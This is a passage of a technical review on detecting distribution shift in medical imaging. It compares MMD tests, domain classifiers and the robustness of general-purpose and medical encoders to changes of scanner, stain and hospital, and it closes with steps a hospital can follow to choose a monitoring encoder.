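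Another reviewer doubted the value of naming the type of shift, because the study did not test whether the label leads to a better correction. The label also leaves out details a hospital would need. "Covariate shift" could mean a new scanner or more elderly patients, as Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge.

### Earlier results on retinal photographs

Roschewitz and colleagues note that in an earlier study of retinal screening, MMD did worse than both output tests and *domain classifiers*, which are networks trained to tell reference images from window images. That study is part of a series in which Lisa Koch and others first asked whether it is enough to look for unusual single images.

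In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested an outlier detector on pictures of handwritten digits, using a window that contained only fives. When the reference set contained no fives, the detector separated the two with an AUROC of 0.96. When the reference set contained all ten digits, the AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than chance. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of these reference images, the detector flagged only 4% of the fives, because no single five was unusual.

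In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They drew each window from a single subgroup, such as women or patients who also had other conditions like cataract. The table shows detection rates with 100 images in each set, after the domain classifier and the MMD test had trained on 1,000 images.

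| Window contains only | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | MMD, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions | 100% | 94% | 40% |
| One ethnic group (average) | 84% | 78% | 35% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 81% | 45% | 15% |
| Women | 8% | 7% | 12% |

With 100 images, the output test detected every shift involving the patients who had other conditions. But an earlier paper on the same photographs, *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (Koch, Schürch and colleagues, 2023), found that with 100 images the output test detected only 24% of shifts in image quality and MMD 22%, while a domain classifier detected all of them. On tissue slides from five hospitals, MMD did better than the output test. The domain classifier performed best most consistently in the series.

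These results don't directly contradict those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because the two groups used different forms of MMD. Koch and colleagues trained a new network instead of using a frozen encoder. They trained it on images from both the reference set and the window, adjusting it to make the MMD between the two sets as large as possible. They suspect that researchers have more experience with training ordinary classifiers than with this method. A SimCLR encoder, by contrast, is trained on a large collection of images before the hospital draws its first window.

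The kernels also differed, since Koch and colleagues multiplied the similarity of two images' features by a similarity computed from the raw pixels. Two photographs with differently placed blood vessels could therefore count as dissimilar even if their features matched, which may have hidden part of the shift. The small images were probably not the main problem, because a domain classifier did much better at the same resolution on three of the four shifts in the table.

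Detection also depends on the type of shift. Other eye conditions can plausibly change the predicted grade of retinopathy, which would give the output test a clear signal, whereas the patient's sex is unlikely to change a pneumonia prediction much. Sex is also harder to see in a retina than in a chest X-ray. Human experts cannot recognise it in retinal photographs, and with 500 test images, the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect 79% of the shifts to women only. These explanations are plausible, but confirming them would require running a frozen self-supervised encoder on the same shifts.

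### Chest X-rays at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied a naturally occurring shift in 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto, covering 2016 to 2020. Their encoder was an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an X-ray and then reconstruct it. They combined the autoencoder's 512-number embedding of each X-ray with the monitored model's 14 predictions, one for each kind of finding, and ran an MMD test on the result.

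One study compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving a 30-day gap between the periods. The test raised an alarm after COVID-19 arrived and again after the first wave ended, each time with a delay. The monitored model's average AUROC hardly changed. The second alarm makes sense because both periods moved forward together, so the test compared the end of the wave with its peak. A hospital that uses such a moving comparison may miss a slow drift, because neighbouring periods will look alike. It needs a fixed reference set to measure how far its images have shifted from those it used to validate the model.

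The COVID-19 shift was also large. With the same number of images, adding men to the window had never produced a significant result. But the pandemic introduced a new disease and also sharply reduced visits for other conditions, so the alarm does not prove that the test responded to signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

In Kore and colleagues' simulated shifts with 4,000 images in each set, the output test was nearly as sensitive as the combined one. This differs from Roschewitz and colleagues' result, probably because the outputs contained much more information. Fourteen predictions about the heart and lungs may depend on age and type of patient much more than a single pneumonia score does. Kore and colleagues also applied MMD to all 14 predictions at once, which, unlike separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, can reveal changes in how the predictions vary together.

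The combined test detected an increase of 5% in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed an increase of 30% for patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Part of it arises because they measured an increase as the share of the window they replaced with patients from one group. Young adults were 6% of all patients, so replacing 5% of the window raised their share by 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 were 62%, so replacing 30% raised their share by only 11.4 points. The difference in sensitivity falls from a factor of 6 to about 2.4 when measured by these changes in share.

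### How resampled shifts differ from real ones

Resampling lets researchers change one proportion while leaving most other things alone, but a real shift usually changes several things at once. For example, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists differences in scanner, prevalence and population between the large chest X-ray collections CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. A combined shift may be easier to detect than any of its parts, but the lower accuracy for mixed shifts suggests that it is harder to label.

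Most of the resampled scanner shifts involve scanners in the reference set. A hospital that replaces its machines will get images from a scanner outside the reference set, which could make the shift easier to detect. When Koch and colleagues filled the window with photographs of worse quality than any in the reference set, even their MMD test detected the shift reliably with about 200 images. Scanner shifts can matter for patients, since *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports substantial losses in performance on some of EMBED's scanners.

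Real false alarm rates may be higher than the simulated ones. In the simulations, a window without a shift is a random draw from images collected over a long period. A hospital's window contains images of whoever came in that month, so a bad flu season or a holiday can make it differ from the reference set. The test has then detected a real change in the images, but the hospital may get an alarm every winter. The hospital can estimate how often this will happen by running the test on past months when it knows the model worked well.

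## Traces of scanner, stain and hospital in pathology encoders

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory has stained and mounted on glass slides. A scanner captures each slide as a very large image, which software cuts into small tiles for an encoder. The stain affects a tile's colour and the scanner affects its sharpness, so an encoder can learn to recognise the hospital as well as the disease. Pathology is a good field for measuring such traces because a laboratory can scan the same slide on six machines, whereas X-raying a patient six times for a study would expose them to unnecessary radiation.

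### Predicting the hospital from an embedding

One way to measure the trace a hospital leaves in frozen embeddings is to train a linear classifier to predict the hospital from them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) did this for ten pathology encoders, using 2,000 tiles from a public collection of tumour slides that covered five medical centres and five types of cancer. The classifiers predicted the centre correctly for 93–99% of tiles, but the cancer type for only 69–83%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 25% of the time on either task.

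The trace also causes diagnostic errors. A breast tile could be mistaken for a colon tile largely because both came from the same centre. De Jong and colleagues examined the breast and colon tiles that a simpler classifier got wrong. This classifier gives each tile the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours with the wrong label would have come from the tile's own centre. For the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

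### The robustness index

A classifier can find a trace even if it accounts for little of the distance between embeddings. To measure whether hospital or biology matters more for that distance, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, introduced PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Its *robustness index* is based on each tile's $k$ nearest neighbours. Let $SO$ be the number of neighbours, added up over all tiles, that have the same class as the tile but come from another hospital. Let $OS$ be the number that have another class but come from the same hospital. Then

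$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

The index excludes neighbours that match the tile in both biology and hospital, or in neither, because they don't help compare the two. It is 1 if all the remaining neighbours match in biology, 0 if they all match in hospital, and 0.5 if they are evenly split.

For example, a tumour tile from hospital A might have 11 neighbours, of which six are tumour tiles from A, three are normal tiles from A, one is a tumour tile from B, and one is a normal tile from B. This tile adds 1 to $SO$ and 3 to $OS$. If a second tile adds 2 to $SO$ and nothing to $OS$, and a third adds nothing to either because it and all 11 of its neighbours are tumour tiles from the same hospital, the index for the three tiles is $3/(3+3)=0.5$.

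(An earlier index by de Jong and colleagues divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same hospital. For the first tile above, it would be 7/9, or 0.78, where the PathoROB index is 0.25. The earlier index can exceed 1, so scores on the two are not comparable.)

*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 encoders in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Kömen and colleagues also tried to remove the traces without retraining, by standardising the images' colours and statistically correcting the embeddings for differences between hospitals. Performance still dropped from one medical centre to another when both steps were used together.

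An encoder with a high index can still carry a trace of the hospital. In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals. They predicted both the hospital and the presence of a tumour from each tile's nearest neighbours. The table shows results for six of these encoders and for DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs.

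| Encoder | Accuracy, hospital | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 92.7% | 98.3% | 0.84 |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 0.81 |
| H-optimus-0 | 96.5% | 98.2% | 0.66 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| UNI | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.11 |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 95.4% | 0.02 |
| DINOv2 | 91.2% | 91.9% | 0.56 |

Random guessing among five hospitals would be right 20% of the time, so even GenBio-PathFM, which had the highest index, retained a clear trace of the hospital. DINOv2 had a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders but was the worst at recognising tumours.

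Grisi and colleagues point out that the index can rest on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, between 10% and 46% of tiles contributed to it, depending on the encoder. The rest, like the third tile in the example, had no neighbours of either relevant kind. The alternative they propose finds each tile's five nearest neighbours of each kind and compares the average distances. The typical tile was closer to the same tissue from other hospitals for 13 encoders, and closer to the wrong tissue from its own hospital for seven. Even with Virchow2, the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13% of tiles. But Camelyon is a hard case, and the hospital dominated for the typical tile with only one encoder on a second collection and with none on a third.

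### The same tissue on several scanners

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so some apparent traces of the hospital could come from biology. Scanning the same tissue on several machines removes this ambiguity. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned 323 lung cancer specimens on six machines from five manufacturers. They tested five frozen encoders (Phikon, UNI, Virchow, GigaPath and H-Optimus-0), each with a small classifier that predicts from a slide whether the tumour has an EGFR gene mutation.

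One measure of the scanner's effect is the standard deviation of the classifier's six raw scores for a specimen, divided by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over specimens, this ratio ranged from 0.324 for H-Optimus-0 to 0.450 for GigaPath, so the choice of scanner changed the scores substantially. UNI was the only encoder whose embeddings did not group by scanner in two-dimensional plots, yet its ratio was 0.401. Such plots are therefore poor evidence that an encoder's embeddings contain no trace of the scanner.

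The ratio itself also has a weakness, because it depends on where the score scale places zero. If two scans of a specimen score 0.5 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.5. Adding 2 to every score lowers it to 0.17, although the scans disagree as much as before and the specimens rank the same.

Another collection of matched scans, PLISM, covers 46 types of human tissue, 13 versions of the standard stain and seven scanners. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) used it to compare their encoder, HERO, with published results for six others. The measures included the cosine similarity between the embeddings of matching tiles, and retrieval, which is how often a tile's true match is among the ten most similar tiles in the other scan.

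| Encoder | Similarity of matching tiles | Retrieval, new scanner | Retrieval, new stain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.933 | 79.3% | 42.4% |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.685 | 74.4% | 32.7% |
| Virchow2 | 0.777 | 60.9% | 30.6% |
| UNI | 0.547 | 53.2% | 16.9% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.557 | 6.4% | 3.0% |

UNI and Phikon-v2 give matching tiles almost the same similarity but differ greatly in how well they retrieve them. If an encoder places all tiles close together, matching tiles will have similar embeddings without being any easier to find, so similarity alone is not very informative. The measured effect of staining is somewhat too large, because the differently stained tiles come from neighbouring slices of tissue and don't contain exactly the same cells.

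HERO, trained on about 575,000 slides, scored 0.892 on PathoROB, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million. This suggests that collecting more slides is not the only way to reduce traces of scanner, stain and hospital, though an independent test would be more convincing because HERO's score comes from the company that built it.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several, including UNI-v2 and Virchow, were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. A classifier can learn to give little weight to stain or scanner traces that its encoder retains.

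Hinke's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Exploring Methods to Assess Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts in Medical Imaging*, applied the MMD permutation test described earlier to DINO and DINOv2 embeddings of matched scans. The scans show 44 skin tumour samples from dogs, each imaged on five machines. The thesis concludes that MMD may detect shifts that don't matter for the classifier, which fits the finding that one of the tumour classifiers in the study worked well across scanners.

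### Retraining encoders to suppress the traces

Matched scans can also serve as training data. For their method, ScanGen, Carloni and colleagues left the encoder frozen and placed a small network between it and the classifier. They trained this network to predict the mutation, to bring scans of the same specimen from different machines together, and to push different specimens from the same machine apart. The scanner part of the training needed only 54 specimens.

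On 224 other specimens, the variation between scanners fell for all five encoders, from 0.389 to 0.121 for Phikon but only from 0.450 to 0.414 for GigaPath. All five also predicted the mutation slightly more accurately. Training on three types of scanner still reduced the variation across all six by 27%, although pairing two similar Leica machines tended to help least.

ScanGen has to be trained again for each new task. Two methods from 2026 change the encoder itself, so that everything built on it benefits. The fully documented one, SPECTRA, comes from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). One training step works as follows:

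1. The program chooses two combinations of scanner and stain from PLISM, such as scanner 1 with stain A and scanner 2 with stain B.
2. It takes tiles from the same 900 places in the tissue under both combinations, giving 1,800 images.
3. For each tile, the network has to pick out the matching tile among the 900 from the other combination, under a contrastive loss similar to SimCLR's.

All 900 candidates share the same scanner and stain, so the network has to rely on the tissue. In ordinary contrastive training, by contrast, a camera's trace can help the network find the match. SPECTRA freezes the original weights and trains added matrices, called low-rank adapters, which are less than 5% of the encoder's size. It then merges them into the encoder.

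Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten encoders and released two of them, Phaet (from Phikon-v2) and Mascaret (from Midnight-12k). According to the SPECTRA paper, they had not published their training method as of September 2026, so other researchers could not reproduce it. The table gives the average PathoROB index for five encoders that both they and the SPECTRA group retrained.

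| Encoder | Original | After SPECTRA | After retraining by Filiot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The SPECTRA figures may be slightly optimistic, because the paper used the PathoROB index to decide which version of each retrained encoder to keep. A separate check used scanners and stains that were absent from SPECTRA's training data. Before retraining, the encoders found the matching tile from another scanner among 256 candidates 75–98% of the time, and afterward they did so more than 99% of the time. For a change of stain, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The check reused tissue from the training set, so it does not show how well the encoders handle new tissue.

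Neither method made the encoders much worse at other tasks. Of the ten encoders that Filiot and colleagues retrained, nine became better at predicting gene activity from tissue, and all ten improved on average at predictions about whole slides. With SPECTRA, classifiers built on several of the encoders gave less accurate probabilities, which matters if a hospital uses a fixed cut-off. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) describes a lighter approach that trains a similar adapter with strong image alterations and also leaves fewer traces of the source dataset.

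### How a cleaner encoder affects the alarm

The same property can make an encoder good for a classifier but bad for monitoring. A new scanner should be easy to detect in embeddings from the original Phikon-v2, but a classifier built on those embeddings is likely to be fragile. A classifier built on Phaet should cope better with the new scanner, but a test on Phaet's embeddings may not detect it.

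That last step is an inference, because both retraining studies evaluated their encoders on robustness, retrieval and accuracy on pathology tasks, and these benchmarks don't measure the power of a shift test before and after retraining.

Filiot and colleagues clustered embeddings of Camelyon slides and measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the tissue type. Their score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Phikon-v2 scored 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour. Phaet, a retrained version of Phikon-v2, scored 0.01 for hospital and 0.67 for tumour, although the retraining used no slides from these hospitals. In Phikon-v2, the direction of greatest variation separated slides by the hospitals' equipment. A test that keeps only the 32 leading principal components would retain that direction, but after retraining, the remaining trace of the hospital may lie in a direction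 that the test discards.

Even so, the trace has probably not disappeared. Phaet's robustness index on Camelyon is 0.70, and Grisi and colleagues could still predict the hospital with 93–98% accuracy from the embeddings of encoders with a similar index. But those predictions relied on labelled examples from each hospital, which an MMD test doesn't have. Its power depends on how large the trace is compared with all the other variation. By the earlier formula for a test on a single number, a trace ten times smaller relative to that variation takes about a hundred times as many slides to detect.

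Retraining may improve a test's power against other shifts, though this too is an inference. Phaet separates tumour from normal tissue much better than Phikon-v2, so it should be better at detecting a rise in the share of tumour tiles.

A laboratory could build its classifier on Phaet and test for shift with both Phaet and the original Phikon-v2, halving the cut-off for each test to keep the false alarm rate down. If only the Phikon-v2 test raises an alarm, a likely explanation is a change of scanner or stain that has little effect on Phaet's embeddings. ScanGen makes this simpler because the frozen encoder's output remains available for monitoring. The drawback of both arrangements is more alarms about changes that don't harm the classifier.

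To find out whether such an alarm matters, the laboratory can rescan some old slides on the new machine and compare the classifier's predictions for each pair of scans, which requires no new diagnoses. The laboratory can also test the paired embeddings for a shift by randomly swapping the two scans within each pair, instead of shuffling all the scans together. Nine slides give 512 possible arrangements and a lowest possible p-value of 2/512, or about 0.004, so a small set of old slides can be enough to confirm a large scanner effect.

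## General-purpose or medical encoder

To monitor for distribution shift, a hospital can use a general-purpose encoder trained on everyday pictures or a medical encoder trained on images such as X-rays, tissue slides or retinal photographs. The argument for a medical encoder is that it should respond to subtle anatomy and disease. Training on pictures of dogs and cars is unlikely to teach a network how a small lung nodule differs from a blood vessel seen end-on, so a general-purpose encoder might give the two nearly the same embedding.

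A general encoder is trained on far more varied images than a medical one, which should help it detect unexpected artefacts. Its training data are also less likely to include the images that the hospital wants to monitor. Because it isn't specialised for one type of medical image, the hospital can maintain a single pipeline for X-rays, MRI scans and skin photographs. In experiments by Roschewitz and colleagues, a self-supervised encoder trained on ImageNet matched or beat the medical encoders, but most of those were small networks of the same type.

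### Fifteen encoders on blood cells

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared 15 frozen encoders on images of single white blood cells. Four were trained on blood cells, two on tissue slides, one (BiomedCLIP) on figures and captions from biomedical papers, and eight on everyday pictures.

For each encoder, they trained a linear classifier to sort cells into five types, using the public Acevedo collection. They tested it on other Acevedo images and, without retraining, on three collections made with different equipment. They measured performance with *macro-F1*. For each cell type, this score combines the share of its cells that the classifier finds and the share of cells assigned to that type that belong to it. The score is then averaged over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. The table shows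 six of the encoders.

| Encoder | Trained on | Acevedo (home) | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedDino | Blood cells | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DinoBloom-S | Blood cells | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| DINOv2-B | Everyday pictures | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| DinoBloom-L | Blood cells | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| Phikon | Tissue slides | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
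| CLIP-B/16 | Everyday pictures | 0.981 | 0.387 | 0.386 | 0.337 |

On the source dataset, all 15 encoders scored between 0.98 and 0.997. On other datasets, their scores fell by 34–72%, according to the paper's summary, though its results give a slightly wider range, from 29% for RedDino on MLL23 to 75% for a small DINOv2 on Raabin. DinoBloom-L, the best encoder on the source dataset, came 10th of 15 on MLL23. Image size explains part of this, because the benchmark used 224 pixels and DinoBloom's default is 518. In a smaller test at 518 pixels, DinoBloom-L's score on MLL23 rose from 0.559 to 0.628, which would put it near the middle of the ranking but still behind RedDino and DinoBloom-S.

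A blood-cell encoder had the highest score on each of the three new collections, so these results don't show that general encoders are better. But the best encoder was DinoBloom-L on Matek and RedDino on the other two, and DINOv2-B was never more than 0.054 behind. A laboratory that chose a blood-cell encoder by its home score would have done worse on MLL23 than if it had used DINOv2-B.

The classifiers also became overconfident on the new collections. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on the original collection. Rescaling the confidence with Acevedo images hardly helped, but rescaling it with 16 to 32 labelled images from the new collection reduced the gap to about 10 points.

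Sharma and Tapadiva then trained classifiers to identify from a cell's embedding which of the four collections it came from. Even among cells of a single type, accuracy averaged 0.990 across 11 encoders, compared with 0.25 by chance. They describe this as recognising the scanner, although the collections also differ in laboratory, staining and patients. Performance under simulated changes predicted performance under real ones poorly. DinoBloom was resistant to simulated stain changes but failed on MLL23, whose images come from a Metafer scanner.

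The audit measures how well a classifier transfers to new data, which is a poor guide to how well a test detects a shift. The accuracy an encoder's classifier lost was almost uncorrelated (−0.09) with how easily the encoder's embeddings revealed the scanner. For monitoring, an accuracy of 0.990 is encouraging because it suggests that almost any of these encoders would reveal a complete change of laboratory. The main measurable change was also in the mean of each embedding dimension, which a two-sample test can detect easily. The choice of encoder should matter more when the change is subtle or affects only part of the window, but the audit did not cover those cases.

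The averages also depend on the mix of cells. Sharma and Tapadiva tried to correct for the scanner by standardising each new batch with its own mean and standard deviation. This helped when the five cell types were equally common, but it lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 when the mix resembled normal blood, where most of these cells are neutrophils. A wave of infections could also shift the average embedding, so a laboratory that sees a shift can't assume that the scanner caused it.

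### Small lesions and tissue slides

The main argument for medical encoders is that they should respond to subtle disease. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, using three medical encoders (RAD-DINO, BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP) and two general ones (DINOv2 and DINOv3). They added small marks and blurred patches, many only a few pixels wide, to half of a large set of chest X-rays, and trained linear classifiers to recognise the altered images from the class token's vector.

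The AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.524, so medical training gave essentially no advantage. By the formula used earlier, a test would need about 2,200 X-rays in each set to detect a shift with an AUROC of 0.524, even if every X-ray in the window had the mark. The patch vectors still contained the information, and using only those at the site of the alteration raised the AUROC to about 1.0. On real calcifications, nodules and masses, patch vectors from the lesion gave an AUROC of at least 0.899 with every encoder. A hospital can't simply copy this method because it doesn't know in advance where a lesion will appear, but it could run a separate test on the patches from a fixed region, such as the corner where a scanner prints its label.

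General encoders are also competitive on medical images in other work. Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025), in *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, report very competitive results at finding abnormalities with DINOv2. *Raptor* (2025) builds embeddings of 3D scans from 2D encoders. In its classification tests, DINOv2 reached an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.850 for the segmentation network SAM and 0.872 for MedSAM, a version of SAM trained on medical images. DINOv2 and SAM were trained for different tasks, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the training images alone.

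Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) come closer to shift detection in *HistoFID*. They used six encoders to measure the Fréchet distance between breast tissue slides from their own archive and slides from TCGA, a public cancer collection. Raw distances aren't comparable across encoders because each encoder has its own scale. Even between two halves of the same archive, the distance ranged from 5.9 with Phikon-v2 to 175.2 with Virchow2. They therefore divided each encoder's distance between the collections by its distance between the two halves.

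| Encoder | Trained on | Ratio, archive to TCGA | Ratio, stain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | Tissue images and captions | 17.4 | 3.74 |
| Phikon-v2 | Tissue slides | 16.6 | 3.72 |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet labels | 16.3 | 3.34 |
| UNI2-h | Tissue slides | 7.8 | 2.56 |
| Virchow2 | Tissue slides | 7.6 | 2.56 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Tissue slides | 7.3 | 2.32 |

Inception-v3, an old network trained on photographs, responded about twice as strongly as three of the largest pathology encoders. This fits the pattern that encoders more robust for diagnosis are less sensitive for monitoring. A higher ratio doesn't guarantee more power, because power also depends on how much the distance varies between samples. Every encoder detected the shift, but it was large, since the archive included kinds of stain that the TCGA slides did not, and each comparison used 25,000 tiles per side.

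### Medical features in Fréchet distances

Researchers who generate artificial medical images have had a similar dispute about the Fréchet Inception Distance. Some have proposed replacing its ImageNet-trained network with one trained on RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million labelled CT, MRI and ultrasound images.

In *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation*, Woodland, Castelo and colleagues (2023) argue against preferring a medical encoder. They trained 16 image generators, four on each of four medical datasets, and ranked them by Fréchet distance using seven ImageNet networks and four RadImageNet networks. Five specialists with medical degrees judged whether images were real. On liver CT scans, all seven ImageNet networks ranked the generator favoured by the specialists' judgments first. Three of the four RadImageNet networks ranked it last, even though RadImageNet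 includes about 300,000 CT images. On chest X-rays, the ImageNet networks ranked the generators in the same order as a panel of radiologists.

Their statistical evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. They report a significant correlation between the specialists' ratings and the distance computed with SwAV, a self-supervised ImageNet network, but the p-value was 0.064, above the 0.05 cut-off they had set.

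In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024) prefer *radiomic* features to both kinds of network. These features are 464 predefined measurements of brightness and texture, some taken after filters have separated fine detail from coarse. Konz and colleagues tested how well each set of features separates familiar from unfamiliar images, scoring each image by its distance from the average of the reference images. The table gives the AUROC.

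| Difference between the images | Radiomic | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI, scanner manufacturer | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Brain MRI, type of scan | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Lower spine, MRI or CT | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Abdomen, MRI or CT | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The learned features could still help detect a change of scanner in breast MRI, despite their AUROC of 0.35. That value means that images from the other manufacturer tended to lie closer to the reference average than the reference scanner's own images did. The score is therefore useless for flagging single images, but it still differs between the two sets. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a two-sided test would need about 53 independent images in each set for 80% power, compared with about 250 for the ImageNet features. Because the images were slices of 3D scans,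 the hospital would have to count patients instead of slices.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Konz and colleagues also found that distances from RadImageNet features failed to match human ratings, in their case of artificial mammograms. Radiomic distances did better, with a correlation of about −0.65, but this is based on only six data points (p ≈ 0.16). Konz and colleagues disagree with Woodland and colleagues mainly because they also judge distances by how well they predict performance on tasks such as outlining a tumour, which is the more relevant standard for monitoring. Radiomic distances had an average correlation of −0.43 with performance, RadImageNet distances −0.36 and ImageNet distances −0.17.

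Neither study settles whether a medical encoder is better for monitoring. The RadImageNet networks learned from labels, so both comparisons leave out self-supervised medical encoders. Konz and colleagues are also evaluating their own measure. But radiomic features have practical advantages for a hospital. They have no training data that could overlap with the reference set, and after an alarm staff can see which measurements changed. They are a more systematic version of the simple image statistics recommended earlier. However, Konz and colleagues found MMD less effective than the Fréchet distance on these features, so an MMD test may not do as well.

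### MedImageInsight, RAD-DINO and RETFound

Three medical encoders are common candidates for detecting distribution shift. The training methods of the last two are those of the versions listed in *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), an audit of frozen encoders for outlining structures in medical images.

| Encoder | Training images | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| MedImageInsight | 3.7 million images from 14 medical fields | Matching images with reports or labels |
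| RAD-DINO | 882,775 chest X-rays from five datasets | DINOv2's self-supervised method |
| RETFound | Retinal photographs | Filling in hidden parts |

MedImageInsight covers radiology, pathology, dermatology and eye images in a single network, so the need to handle several types of medical image is a weaker reason to choose a general encoder. Its licence allows commercial use, and researchers have tried it in hospital monitoring. But like other encoders trained on text or labels, its embeddings may change little when the image grain is slightly different. RAD-DINO and RETFound avoid that problem, but each is meant for one type of image.

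Microsoft makes both MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO, and it also published the best-known comparison of the two. *Medical imaging embeddings bake-off* (jamesonmerkow, 2025), a post on the company's blog, reports results on 8,842 chest X-rays from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Simple classifiers built on MedImageInsight reached an average AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 91.0% for Google's MedSigLIP, 90.7% for RAD-DINO and 82.8% for BiomedCLIP.

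This is a vendor's claim about its own product, although university researchers collaborated on the study. It is also of little help in choosing an encoder for monitoring. The comparison measured only classification and left out DINOv2 and similar general encoders. Three of its seven categories were tubes and lines, which are very different from a subtle change in the lungs. In the shift tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, RETFound did about as well as a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet.

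### Encoders that have already seen the data

The test can raise false alarms if the encoder was trained on the reference set. In an extreme case, an encoder could memorise its training images, giving each of them the embedding 1 and every other image the embedding 0. If the reference images were among them, every new window would raise an alarm, even if the scanner and the mix of patients stayed the same. The earlier proof that different embeddings imply different images assumes that the encoder was fixed before the images were drawn, which is false for a reference set it was trained on. Real encoders memorise far less, but even weak memorisation could raise the false alarm rate.

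Overlap can also distort a comparison between encoders. An encoder trained on images from both scanners in a benchmark may separate them unusually well, yet do no better than other encoders on a scanner that none of them has seen. Sharma and Tapadiva showed how much exposure can matter by further training a small DINOv2 on labelled cells from Matek. A classifier that used this encoder and was trained on Acevedo improved by 0.281 on Matek and by 0.148 on MLL23, which the encoder had not seen. These results overstate the effect of ordinary pretraining, because the encoder learned the cell types as well as the scanner.

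Overlap with DinoBloom's training data can't be ruled out in their main audit. DinoBloom's developers trained it on all the collections except Acevedo, and MLL23 corresponds to what they described as an internal dataset. Yet DinoBloom-L did badly on MLL23, so exposure doesn't guarantee a good result. Because Phikon-v2's training data include TCGA, Bhat and colleagues sensibly used their own archive as the main reference. But Phikon-v2's ratio of 16.6 still involves TCGA, so exposure may have affected it.

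General-purpose encoders may also have trained on public medical images, since web image collections can contain them. The best way to avoid this overlap is to compare encoders on private images taken after the developers collected their training data.

### Choosing an encoder by measurement

Published rankings depend heavily on the task and the data, so a hospital should use its own images to test a few candidates, such as a general self-supervised encoder, a medical one and a set of radiomic features.

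1. **List the shifts that matter.** These are changes that could plausibly harm the monitored model and that the hospital's records would not reveal anyway. A new version of the scanner's software is a good example.
2. **Create them from real images where possible.** The hospital can resample its archive to change the share of one scanner or patient group. It can also compare images from before and after a past scanner replacement, matching the patients by age, sex and reason for the scan.
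3. **Fix the rest of the pipeline.** Every candidate should get the same images, with its settings chosen in advance.
4. **Measure power at the expected window size.** If the hospital will test 500 X-rays a week, it should draw windows of 500, run the test about 200 times for each shift and count the alarms. It should keep images of the same patient together.
5. **Measure false alarms.** The hospital should repeat the test on random windows without a shift and on real past months in which the model worked well.

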